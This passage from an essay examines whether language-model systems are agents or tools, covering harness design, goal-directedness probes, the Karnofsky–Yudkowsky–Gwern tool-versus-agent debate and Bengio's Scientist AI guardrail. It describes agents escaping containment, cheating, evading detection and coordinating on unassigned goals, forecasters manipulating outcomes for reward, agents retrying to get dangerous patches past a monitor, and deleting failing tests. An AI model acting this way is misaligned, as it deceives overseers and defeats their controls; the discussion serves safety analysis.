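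The last study divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hacking and directed it step by step, and a separate component that carried it out. In the medium version, the executing component scored 78 for causality and the language model scored 69. People must therefore respond to more than who chose the steps, and Carro and Lagnado think the executing component scored higher because it was closer to the harm. The user scored only 25, compared with 51 when the story described the AI as a single system, although the user gave the same instruction in both.

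## Is a language model an agent, a tool or a part of one?

Real AI systems have separate parts, much like the AI in Carro and Lagnado's last story, and people use "the AI" to mean at least three different things.

People use "the AI" to mean three different things. One is the trained model, a very large stored set of numbers that does nothing until software runs it. Another is a single call to the model, in which a program sends it text and the model produces a reply one short piece at a time. Each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so a call contains a loop, but nothing from outside normally enters that loop before the reply is complete. The third is a model running in a harness, the ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it chooses and adds the results to the text for the next call.

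A stored model is not an agent, because it does nothing until it is run. A single call that suggests a repair is like the route planner, since the user decides what to do with the answer. Only the running system observes the results of its actions. In the textbook vocabulary, the model is closest to a policy, and the harness supplies the sensors and effectors. Guo and colleagues define a language-model agent as a model paired with a harness. They divide the harness into six parts, which handle observations, the text the model sees, the loop, actions, stored records, and checks on what the system may do.

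### Fixing a bug, step by step

Suppose an online shop's account page crashes for customers who have never ordered anything. A developer tells a bug-fixing agent to repair it. The harness sends the model this instruction and a list of actions it may request: read a file, edit a file or run the tests.

| Step | What the model chooses | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the error | To run the tests | Runs them and returns the error: the program divided by zero while averaging a customer's orders |
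| Choose a file | To open the file that calculates averages | Checks that the model may read this file, then returns its contents |
| Edit | To make the average 0 when there are no orders | Saves the change |
| Run the tests | To run them again | Runs them in a sandbox, closed off from the rest of the computer |
| See a failure | Nothing yet | Adds the results to the record and calls the model again. The crash has gone, but the page now says "Average order: $0" where a second test expects "No orders yet" |
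| Revise | To undo the edit, open the account page's own file and make it check for orders first | Saves the changes, runs the tests on request and reports that they pass |
| Stop | To describe the repair and request nothing more | Ends the loop and shows the description to the developer |

Here, "chooses" need only mean that the model's output determines which permitted action happens next. The harness would run the same way if the model chose to delete the failing test.

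But the harness affects the choices too. To save space, it might return only the last twenty lines of the test results. If the second failure appeared higher up, the model would probably report that it had fixed the bug. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work on a system called SWE-agent, whose developers substantially improved its results on a software benchmark by redesigning the interface between the model and the computer, without changing the model. The harness should therefore be counted as part of the agent.

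### The same job as a workflow

A developer could also write the job as a workflow, a sequence of steps fixed in ordinary code. The program runs the tests, sends the error to the model and prompts it for the name of the file to open. It opens that file, prompts the model for a corrected version, saves that version and runs the tests again. If they fail, it prompts the model for another correction, up to three times.

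This workflow uses the same model and is even a closed loop, because a failed test leads to another attempt. But it might never find the repair in the table, because the change belongs in the account page's file and no step lets the model open a second file. If the model replied that the problem was elsewhere, the program would save that reply in the averages file as if it were code.

The developer could add a step that prompts the model to decide whether another file is needed. Each such branch gives the model a little more control over the sequence, so there is no sharp point at which a workflow becomes an agent. Bent quotes two companies that draw the line differently. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires only that a language model "decide the control flow of an application", which one branch might satisfy. Anthropic's definition, in which models "dynamically direct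 their own processes and tool usage", seems to require more.

### What engineers mean by "agent"

The software developer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter and used a language model to sort them into 13 groups. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) settles on a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and "tools" here are functions that the harness can run, such as a web search. The goal determines when the loop should stop. Either a person or another model can set the goal.

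Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents with processes, the operating system's units of running software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster's agent has four parts:

- a goal, which may be incomplete or change over time;
- a policy generator, which works out a course of action while the system is running;
- a memory that persists across interactions and affects later behavior;
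- an interface through which the system observes and acts on its environment.

This excludes a language model with no memory. It also excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a desired state by applying corrections its developer specified in advance, roughly as a thermostat does for a room.

Foster accepts that a trained model is a fixed function while it runs, and in that sense it executes a policy just as the operator does. It differs from the operator because nobody had to list the relevant behaviors or describe the task's environment beforehand. Older planning programs, including one that controlled a spacecraft about 25 years ago, also worked out their actions at runtime, but engineers had first given them an explicit model of what each action would do. For the language model, nobody wrote down in advance how editing the averages file would affect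 the account page. Foster presents the difference as a continuum from fixed procedures to open-ended generation of policies, which fits the way a workflow can gain one branch at a time.

The memory requirement is harder to apply because "across interactions" could mean from one step to the next or from one job to the next. The bug-fixing agent remembers its earlier steps, but under the stricter, job-to-job reading, an agent that starts every job afresh does not qualify. Bent's requirement that a system keep track of its environment "between interactions" has the same ambiguity. On the stricter reading, giving the bug-fixing agent a file of notes could turn it from a non-agent into an agent, even if it then repaired the account page in the same steps. Willison avoids this problem by counting the record of earlier steps as short-term memory and treating long-term memory as something extra tools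 can supply.

### Do the official definitions count models?

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, survey eleven official and private definitions and criticise two European ones for "mistaking the number of agents for the nature of agency". They point out that a single model in a loop, with permission to change a live database, can do far more harm than several models that only exchange messages. They are right about where the risk lies, but their criticism may not describe the two definitions fairly.

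The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) reserves the term "Agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents, such as a medical system in which one agent analyzes scans, another retrieves the patient's records, a third suggests diagnoses and a fourth coordinates the other three. The report calls single systems "AI agents" and doesn't count those built for jobs such as code generation as Agentic AI.

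However, the report does cover the loop. It describes systems that adapt to the results of their actions, detect their failures and correct their mistakes. The bug-fixing agent does all of this, so it fits the description even though the label excludes it.

The other definition, which Osmond and Jego attribute to the European Commission, reserves the term for a coordinated group of agents that divide a job between them, though the Commission's web page announcing the report that contains it, *Agentic AI* (2026), names the Stepup Startups Consortium as the publisher. The Commission's guidance on its AI law, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, is more cautious. It says that the law does not define "AI agent", but reports broad agreement that an agent must process input from its environment and act on it. It adds that people sometimes use "Agentic AI" for combinations of agents.

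The guidance doesn't count models as agents, but it doesn't require a loop in which the results of an action return to the system. A system that makes a single model call to read an email and issue one command to file it would qualify. This makes little legal difference, since the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to agents anyway.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads the EDPS and the consortium's report more generously, as describing systems that perform sequences of actions with little human involvement in the intermediate steps. The distinction between one agent and several also appears outside Europe's institutions. Inria (2026) quotes a working paper by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, that uses "AI agents" for single systems and "Agentic AI" for coordinated groups.

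The table applies these definitions to six systems. The last column covers only the EDPS's narrower term.

| System | Willison | Foster | Bent | European Commission guidance | "Agentic AI" for the EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that suggests a repair | No | No | No | No | No |
| One call that issues a command | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fixed workflow with retries | No | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
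| Bug-fixing agent that starts each job afresh | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |
| The same agent with notes from earlier jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several such agents and a coordinator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How much do people delegate?

In November 2025, the EDPS wrote that nobody had yet built agentic systems that could manage complex business processes independently. Some companies were already making bolder claims. Osmond and Jego discuss a tool that the Bank of Singapore announced in October 2025 for writing reports on the source of clients' wealth. The bank said that agentic systems could "independently start tasks", but this one writes a report only after a relationship manager uploads the documents.

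Software developers can let an agent make most of the choices between the instruction and the result. Guo and colleagues describe coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex as independently diagnosing and fixing problems across a project's entire code. In the account-page example, the developer gave one instruction and then read a description of the repair. Such an agent can use tests to check whether a change has worked, which is probably one reason people can delegate so much in programming.

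### Looking for a goal inside the model

An agent that finishes such a job may be pursuing the goal it was given, or it may be following habits that happen to suit the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of goals in both a system's behavior and its internal activity. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text picture of a whole grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes.

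The model made the best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. On open grids it never made a wrong move, but in the most maze-like grids it chose the best move only 67% of the time. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on a simple habit such as usually moving right.

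In another test, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked its way, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions.

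Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small separate networks that read information from the model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned about its move, the best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It missed many of the walls, but on average it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid to the immediate choice.

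The researchers then compared the model's moves with these decoded maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map. They take this as a sign that many mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. That is plausible, but some of the matches may be luck, since on open ground two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than they fitted the maps (about 87% compared with 83%). The fit with the maps improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes any move more likely to count as right.

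The evidence for plans is weaker. A probe applied to the model's activity before it reasoned could correctly predict all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed only 0.1% of the time, but it is easy to beat because a path along a corridor repeats the same move.

The most important gap is that the researchers found information about the grid and the goal inside the model, but did not show that the model uses the maps they decoded to choose its moves. If it does, changing a map should change the moves. When the researchers altered one layer of the network at the points they had been probing, the moves stayed the same. They could change the moves only by altering every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. The study also covers only one model, which could see the whole grid. The researchers chose this setup partly because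 language models, including the most advanced ones they observed, did badly when they could see only part of the grid.

### Frozen numbers, changing behavior

A trained policy usually fails Kenton and colleagues' causal test because developers freeze it, and they normally freeze a language model's weights during use too. Osmond and Jego stress that when governments and companies say an agent is "learning", the harness is often just inserting earlier text into the next call. But Guo and colleagues note that a frozen model can still change its behavior in response to instructions, examples and documents.

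The experiment with the key and the door comes close to the causal test. Without the door, the model didn't need the key to reach the goal, and it went from always fetching the key to fetching it in about one run in six. We would expect this if it fetched the key mostly to reach the goal. But the model could see that the door was gone. In a harder test, the experimenter would change the effects of the model's actions without telling it.

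Suppose someone secretly makes the shop's program load a second copy of the account page's file, so that edits to the first copy do nothing. The agent edits the first copy, runs the tests and sees the same error. If it then looks for the reason, finds the second copy and edits that, it has changed its approach because its first edit didn't work. As a control, the developer could say that the account page no longer matters. An agent pursuing the developer's goal should then stop trying to repair the page.

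If we say that the mouse on the ice changes its policy when it learns, we should say the same of the agent. The rule that turns the agent's whole record into its next action is the same as before, and only the record has grown. But if the mouse has a fixed way of learning from experience, the rule that turns its whole history into its next choice is fixed too.

A running system that found the second copy would therefore pass the test for that change. A single call to the model can't pass, because it ends before any result comes back. Unless the harness keeps notes, the system will start its next job by editing the wrong copy again, whereas the mouse will still remember where the cheese was. The model needs its record to adapt, which is another reason to regard the model as part of an agent.

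### What divides the two sides?

None of this settles whether the running system has agency in a deeper sense, and some people who call it an agent don't think it does. Willison and Bent both use "agent" as the name for a kind of software. Willison says in the same post that people can form their own goals and take responsibility for their decisions, and that AI agents can do neither. Bent uses the word "agenticness" to avoid making claims about agency.

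Guo and colleagues go further with a functional account, in which anything that maintains a goal-directed loop with its environment is an agent, whatever it runs on. The bug-fixing system does this, and it seems to fit Bergerot's view that current AI has some dimensions of agency to a limited degree.

At the symposium that Facal reports on, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that language models have beliefs or intentions, and Barandiaran described them as intelligence without agency. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had earlier said nearly the opposite, calling such models "intelligence-free" agents. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier (2023) rejects Floridi's claim that the models lack intelligence and questions whether they are agents. Van Lier holds that an agent should be something that things can be "up to".

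Barandiaran's view fits the three conditions for minimal agency. Engineers drew the boundary of the bug-fixing system, and the developer supplied its goal. If the account page keeps crashing, nothing happens to the model, and its numbers stay the same. Gardner and Baulin (2025) take a similar position in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* They call language-model systems "agentic", meaning they give the impression of agency, and reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which so far means living things.

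Gardner and Baulin also argue that words such as "beliefs" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics of what a model computes. Osmond and Jego similarly say that a model doesn't weigh options, because it only predicts the next piece of text. This argument is much weaker, since one could equally say that a brain only passes signals between neurons. Even if the word "planning" adds nothing to the equations, knowing that the system is trying to make the tests pass helps a developer guess which file it will open next, which no one could work out by hand from the model's numbers.

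The two sides disagree about whether doing what agents do is enough to make a system an agent. On functional accounts, it is. Barandiaran argues that an agent must also maintain itself and have goals of its own. Someone who says a language model isn't an agent because it lacks beliefs and intentions rejects the functional view only if those states involve more than behaving in the right way. A follower of Dennett would say they don't, and could say that the bug-fixing system has a belief about where the error is.

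The evidence that would persuade someone therefore depends on their objection. If researchers could edit a model's internal map of a maze and the model then walked to the goal's new position on that map, it would be harder to deny that the model had anything like beliefs. This would not answer Barandiaran's objection, because the model's existence still wouldn't depend on reaching the goal. Software that had to earn the money for its own servers would come closer to answering it, but that would not strengthen the case that the software had beliefs.

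A lack of beliefs also wouldn't rule out the minimal agency that Barandiaran grants to bacteria. The bug-fixing system could still be an agent in the way a bacterium is, even if Hattiangadi is right about beliefs and intentions. To exclude it, we would also have to accept that goals must come from self-maintenance, and we have reason to doubt that because a honeybee dies when it stings.

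## Could a very capable AI be kept as a tool?

A developer can build software that shows a capable model's suggestions to a person but doesn't let the model act on them. Holden Karnofsky thought that even an AI more intelligent than any human could work this way. He first explained the idea in 2011, in a phone call and emails with Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

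Karnofsky developed the idea in a 2012 essay criticizing the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to build "Friendly" AI, meaning an agent whose goals would be good for humanity. He complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would have to be an agent. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces this part of the essay, which describes two short procedures:

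| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Work out which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user this action, its likely effects along the way and other actions that score well | Carry out the action |

Karnofsky took Google Maps as his model. It scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and a driver who doesn't like the best-scoring one can change the settings and look at another. The program may misunderstand a request and put a bad route at the top, but he saw no reason for it to trick anyone, because neither scoring routes nor displaying them involves getting the driver to take one. *Tools versus agents*, another forum post, imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, but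 if a tool only listed them, a person could reject that plan.

In the emails, Karnofsky described the tool in a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action whose outcome scores best. Changing "report" to "execute" in the last line would make it an agent. Karnofsky thought only the prediction step would require more than people and computers could already do. Tallinn replied that this step was the one that worried him.

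### A loop around the tool

Tallinn's first concern was that working out an answer could itself have side effects. Given a hard enough question, a powerful system might turn the whole planet into computer hardware to answer it. Karnofsky's design rules this out by definition, since the program works only with the data and hardware it already has. It can recommend collecting more data, but a person has to agree.

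Tallinn then pointed out that someone could easily undo this restriction by writing a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and sends it. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy, though he wasn't certain that a program limited to sending data could achieve as much as a well-funded person. He was more worried about such a person using the tool. He wrote that a tool this capable would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, including control of the world. He thought it would be safe with well-meaning users who let other people put checks on them.

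So even Karnofsky's tool is safe only while the people around it behave well. That is a serious limitation, but a Friendly agent would have a similar one if a thief could copy it and replace its goals.

Tallinn also suspected that the tool seemed safe only because Karnofsky was imagining a limited one. Either it would be worse than people at something important, such as programming or predicting human behavior, or it could answer any question and seemed harmless only because the examples were about things like driving. Karnofsky replied that a tool might be able to cure every disease and still be unable to improve its own method of prediction, because evolution had shaped the human method through millions of years of trial and error, which the tool couldn't repeat. He added that its owners could decline to install any improvements it did find.

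### Plans that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to the essay in 2012. He began with the step both procedures share. Even a route planner has too many possible routes to examine them all, so it uses shortcuts to decide which ones to consider. A planner for problems of every kind would have vastly more possibilities to search. Its answer would depend partly on how it scored plans and partly on which plans its search happened to generate easily.

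Yudkowsky argued that the tool would also have to do original research to find better plans than people do. His example was the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. People can't find such solutions by ordinary planning. They had to invent a new method and run it on computers, and a tool that outdid them would need to be able to do the same.

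The user would then have to make sense of the result. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the user can't work out whether the protein will fold as predicted.

Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't think as he does either. A printout of its calculations would mean nothing to him, but the map on the screen lets him judge the route. Developers had repeatedly built such displays, and he expected them to keep doing so. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won Netflix's competition to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of finding out. He later wrote that he saw no clear way to resolve the disagreement.

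How much this matters depends on the question. Anyone can check the factors of a huge number by multiplying them, however the program found them. Scientists can test a protein in a laboratory before giving it to a patient. But nobody can try out a twenty-year plan for a country's economy before adopting it, and people would especially want help with problems like that. Users may also stop checking. Gwern warns in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the more people trust a tool, the less they will examine its answers before acting on them.

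Yudkowsky argues that requiring the tool to make itself understood would not be enough. If it chooses its explanation by predicting how the user will react, then the explanation is an action, and the tool may choose one that misleads the user. Even a goal that seems harmless, such as accuracy, can cause trouble. Suppose a system has to forecast whether a bank will fail. If it publishes the forecast "survive", the bank survives 80% of the time. If it publishes "fail", depositors panic, and the bank fails 99% of the time. If developers reward the system whenever its published forecasts come true, it will earn more reward on average by publishing "fail" and bringing down the bank.

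Karnofsky's tool has no such reward, since it only works out an answer and displays it. However, developers could add one by accident if they trained a system on how well its past advice had turned out.

### When the best plan is to stop being a tool

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong considers a user who asks a tool AI for the best plan that uses only the resources the user controls. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better than anything else the user has. For almost any goal, the highest-scoring plan could therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without stating it openly, either as a side effect or by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

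Despite the title, the basic argument doesn't require the tool to want anything. A company might ask the tool for the cheapest way to answer its customers' email. Hiring ten people would cost $500,000 a year, and connecting the tool to the inbox would cost $20,000. An honest tool would recommend the connection.

One reader objected that a tool told to do a limited task "and stop" would not create an agent, because the agent would carry on after the tool was supposed to have stopped. Armstrong replied that a tool could suggest a plan and stop as instructed, but the plan could still turn it into an agent. The reader was not convinced and pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells.

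Armstrong is right that the instruction to stop limits only the tool's own run, not what happens when somebody follows its advice. But if the company understands what the plan involves, it can still refuse to connect the inbox. His argument is therefore most worrying when combined with Yudkowsky's, where the plan is too complicated for anyone to notice what it would do. The email example also suggests that the tool's advice may hardly matter, since companies can see for themselves that an agent would be cheaper.

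### Waiting for a person

Gwern makes two arguments against relying on tools, one about money and the other about intelligence. The first is that a person who has to approve every action slows everything down. Suppose a trading program and its human supervisor each take half of the time needed for a decision. Making the program ten times faster would make decisions only 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed. If the supervisor were also removed, the program that is ten times faster would make decisions 20 times as fast as before. So the faster the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the human.

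The human may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the human mainly chose between moves the computer suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

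Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. If somebody gives it test results for random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand. If it chooses each temperature itself, it can halve the remaining range with every test and finish in ten. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game had contained.

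This is good evidence that choosing data helps, but the melting-point program can only pick a temperature. Karnofsky had already accepted that a tool could take a fixed set of simple, safe actions to collect data, and thought developers could gradually remove human review from steps that had proved reliable. Gwern also counts it as an action when a neural network focuses on some parts of its input or controls how long it computes. These actions don't require new input from the environment, so a system can take them and still only answer questions.

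Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so it can do whatever a tool can do. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent can learn when acting doesn't help. The proof concerns only performance, and an agent that can behave like a tool may still be much harder to control than a system that can only behave like one.

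### Intelligence without agency?

Eric Drexler expected tools to do much better. In his services model, published in 2019, advanced AI is a large collection of services that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of these services develop new ones, so AI could improve rapidly without any one system rewriting itself or pursuing a long-term goal. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler thinks narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

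The leading systems turned out much less specialized than this. The same language model can translate the document and help with the circuit. Drexler's account fits how people use these systems somewhat better than it fits the systems themselves. A bug-fixing agent typically gets a limited job and stops when the job is done, even though the model inside it could do many others.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that agents and tools will specialize rather than compete. He accepts that people will build agents and that humans won't always be involved in their decisions. But he thinks the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a model to make predictions from a fixed set of data. He says developers spent 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, on teaching it to predict the next piece of text, and very little on turning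 it into a chatbot. In his view, most of the system's ability comes from the predictor, and the later training makes only small adjustments to it.

This is a strong reply to Gwern's argument about learning, since such models acquired a wide range of abilities from text they had no part in choosing. It is weaker as a forecast, because developers have since used much more computation for reinforcement learning, and even a small share of it can make a large difference to what a system does. Also, a forklift works the same way whether a person or a program is driving it, so Barak's point is about where the intelligence comes from and doesn't establish whether the whole system will be a tool.

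A predictor trained on human text may also have some agency. Gwern had thought this risk was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents.

### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build a predictor without that problem. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero paper, divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero plans to make the system very intelligent while limiting its affordances and preventing it from having goals of its own.

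LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* blames unwanted goals partly on how developers train AI assistants. Training an assistant to please people makes it "care" about the effects of what it writes, which can lead to flattery and to goals that nobody intended. The Predictor, the central part of the Scientist AI, receives a statement and gives the probability that it is true. It is never trained to please people.

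Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor honest. The first is contextualization, which separates facts from what people have said about them. Suppose a builder's brochure says that a bridge is safe. The training data would record this as the builder's claim and use different wording for verified facts. A user could then ask how likely it is that the bridge is safe, instead of what a builder would say about it. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a system trained this way might withhold what it knows but would not lie.

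The second feature is consequence invariance, meaning the effects of the Predictor's answers never influence its training. In the bank example, the Predictor would get no reward for a forecast that came true because people had read it, so it would have no incentive to start a panic. But it still wouldn't know which forecast to give, because more than one would be accurate if published. The chance of failure would be 20% if the bank published a forecast of 20%, and 99% if it published 99%. The bank could avoid this problem by asking how likely it is to fail if nobody publishes a forecast.

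A team led by Bengio released the formal argument in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The paper distinguishes predicting what agents will do from making predictions in order to influence what happens. A Predictor can forecast a fraud without committing one, and can even forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as it doesn't choose the answers for their effects.

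Researchers could check this using the experimental approach to goals. They could ask the Predictor how likely the bank is to fail if nobody publishes a forecast, sometimes telling it that they will keep its answer secret and sometimes that they will publish it. The honest answer is the same in both cases, so a consistent difference would be a sign that the Predictor was trying to influence the outcome.

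Bengio also argues that predictors with hidden goals are an exponentially small proportion of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. This is reassuring only if training is no more likely to produce those predictors than others. Training doesn't pick predictors at random, so the argument depends on the details of contextualization and consequence invariance.

LawZero expects the Predictor to sometimes work with other systems. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes two uses for a Scientist AI: speeding up scientific research and acting as a guardrail for agents, whoever built them. A scientist who asks it questions is using it as a tool in Karnofsky's sense. As a guardrail, it becomes part of a larger system that acts.

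*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The agent is a scaffold outside the Predictor, and this scaffold receives the goal and makes the plan. The Predictor estimates the plan's likely consequences, and another part of the system compares these estimates with safety limits set in advance. For instance, if the limit on the probability of a serious outage were 1% and the Predictor's estimate were 4%, the system might block the patch or refer it to a person.

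However, an agent can keep trying. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one dangerous patch in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that submits a hundred different dangerous patches has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The designers can limit the number of attempts or investigate repeated rejections, and *AI Safety* argues that the Predictor needs independent checks and controls around it. The whole system's safety therefore depends on more than the Predictor's honesty.

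By late 2026 the project had a formal safety case, but Be Giant described the system itself as still under construction. A mathematical argument can show what an ideal Predictor would do, but not how closely a real neural network will match it. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents the design mainly as a way to watch and block models already in use, which is a more modest aim than replacing agents with tools.

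### Outcompeted, or impossible?

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that tools should be "our default picture" of how very capable AI would work. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum discussion, one participant credited him with partly foreseeing the boom in systems such as ChatGPT, which answered a question and then waited for the next one. The same participant thought Gwern was proving right in the end, because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

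That judgment has held up. By late 2026, companies had widely deployed the leading models as agents. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together toward goals nobody had given them. Karnofsky had hoped to avoid this kind of harm by using tools.

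He was also only half right about how the software would work. He guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before acting, so programmers could display the list instead of having the software carry out the highest-scoring action. A language model without a harness can't carry out its suggestions, but it doesn't normally produce a list of scored alternatives that people could inspect. Its explanation of a suggestion is just more text from the same model. A chatbot is therefore a tool, but it lacks much of the transparency he was counting on.

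Yudkowsky's reply has also held up only partly. He listed understanding what the user wants among the parts of the design that Karnofsky had left unexplained, but getting a system to understand a request has turned out to be easier than checking its answer. Another participant in the 2023 discussion observed that chatbots already interpreted most requests with a good deal of common sense and didn't take them too literally.

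The success of agents supports Gwern's claim that tools will lose commercially, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable tool is possible or would be safe. Customers would pay more for finished work than for advice even if tools were just as intelligent and perfectly safe. Similarly, leaded gasoline outsold unleaded for decades even though cars could run without lead.

Commercial failure would still matter for safety, since a safe tool doesn't help much if nearly everyone uses an agent instead. Karnofsky expected some people to argue that developers would build agents to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do that would not slow down to make the agent Friendly either, so the answer was security measures to stop them. He also hoped that a capable tool could help researchers work out how to build a safe agent. For that, the few developers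 with the most advanced systems would have to keep them as tools until the research was done, but tools would not have to outsell agents forever.
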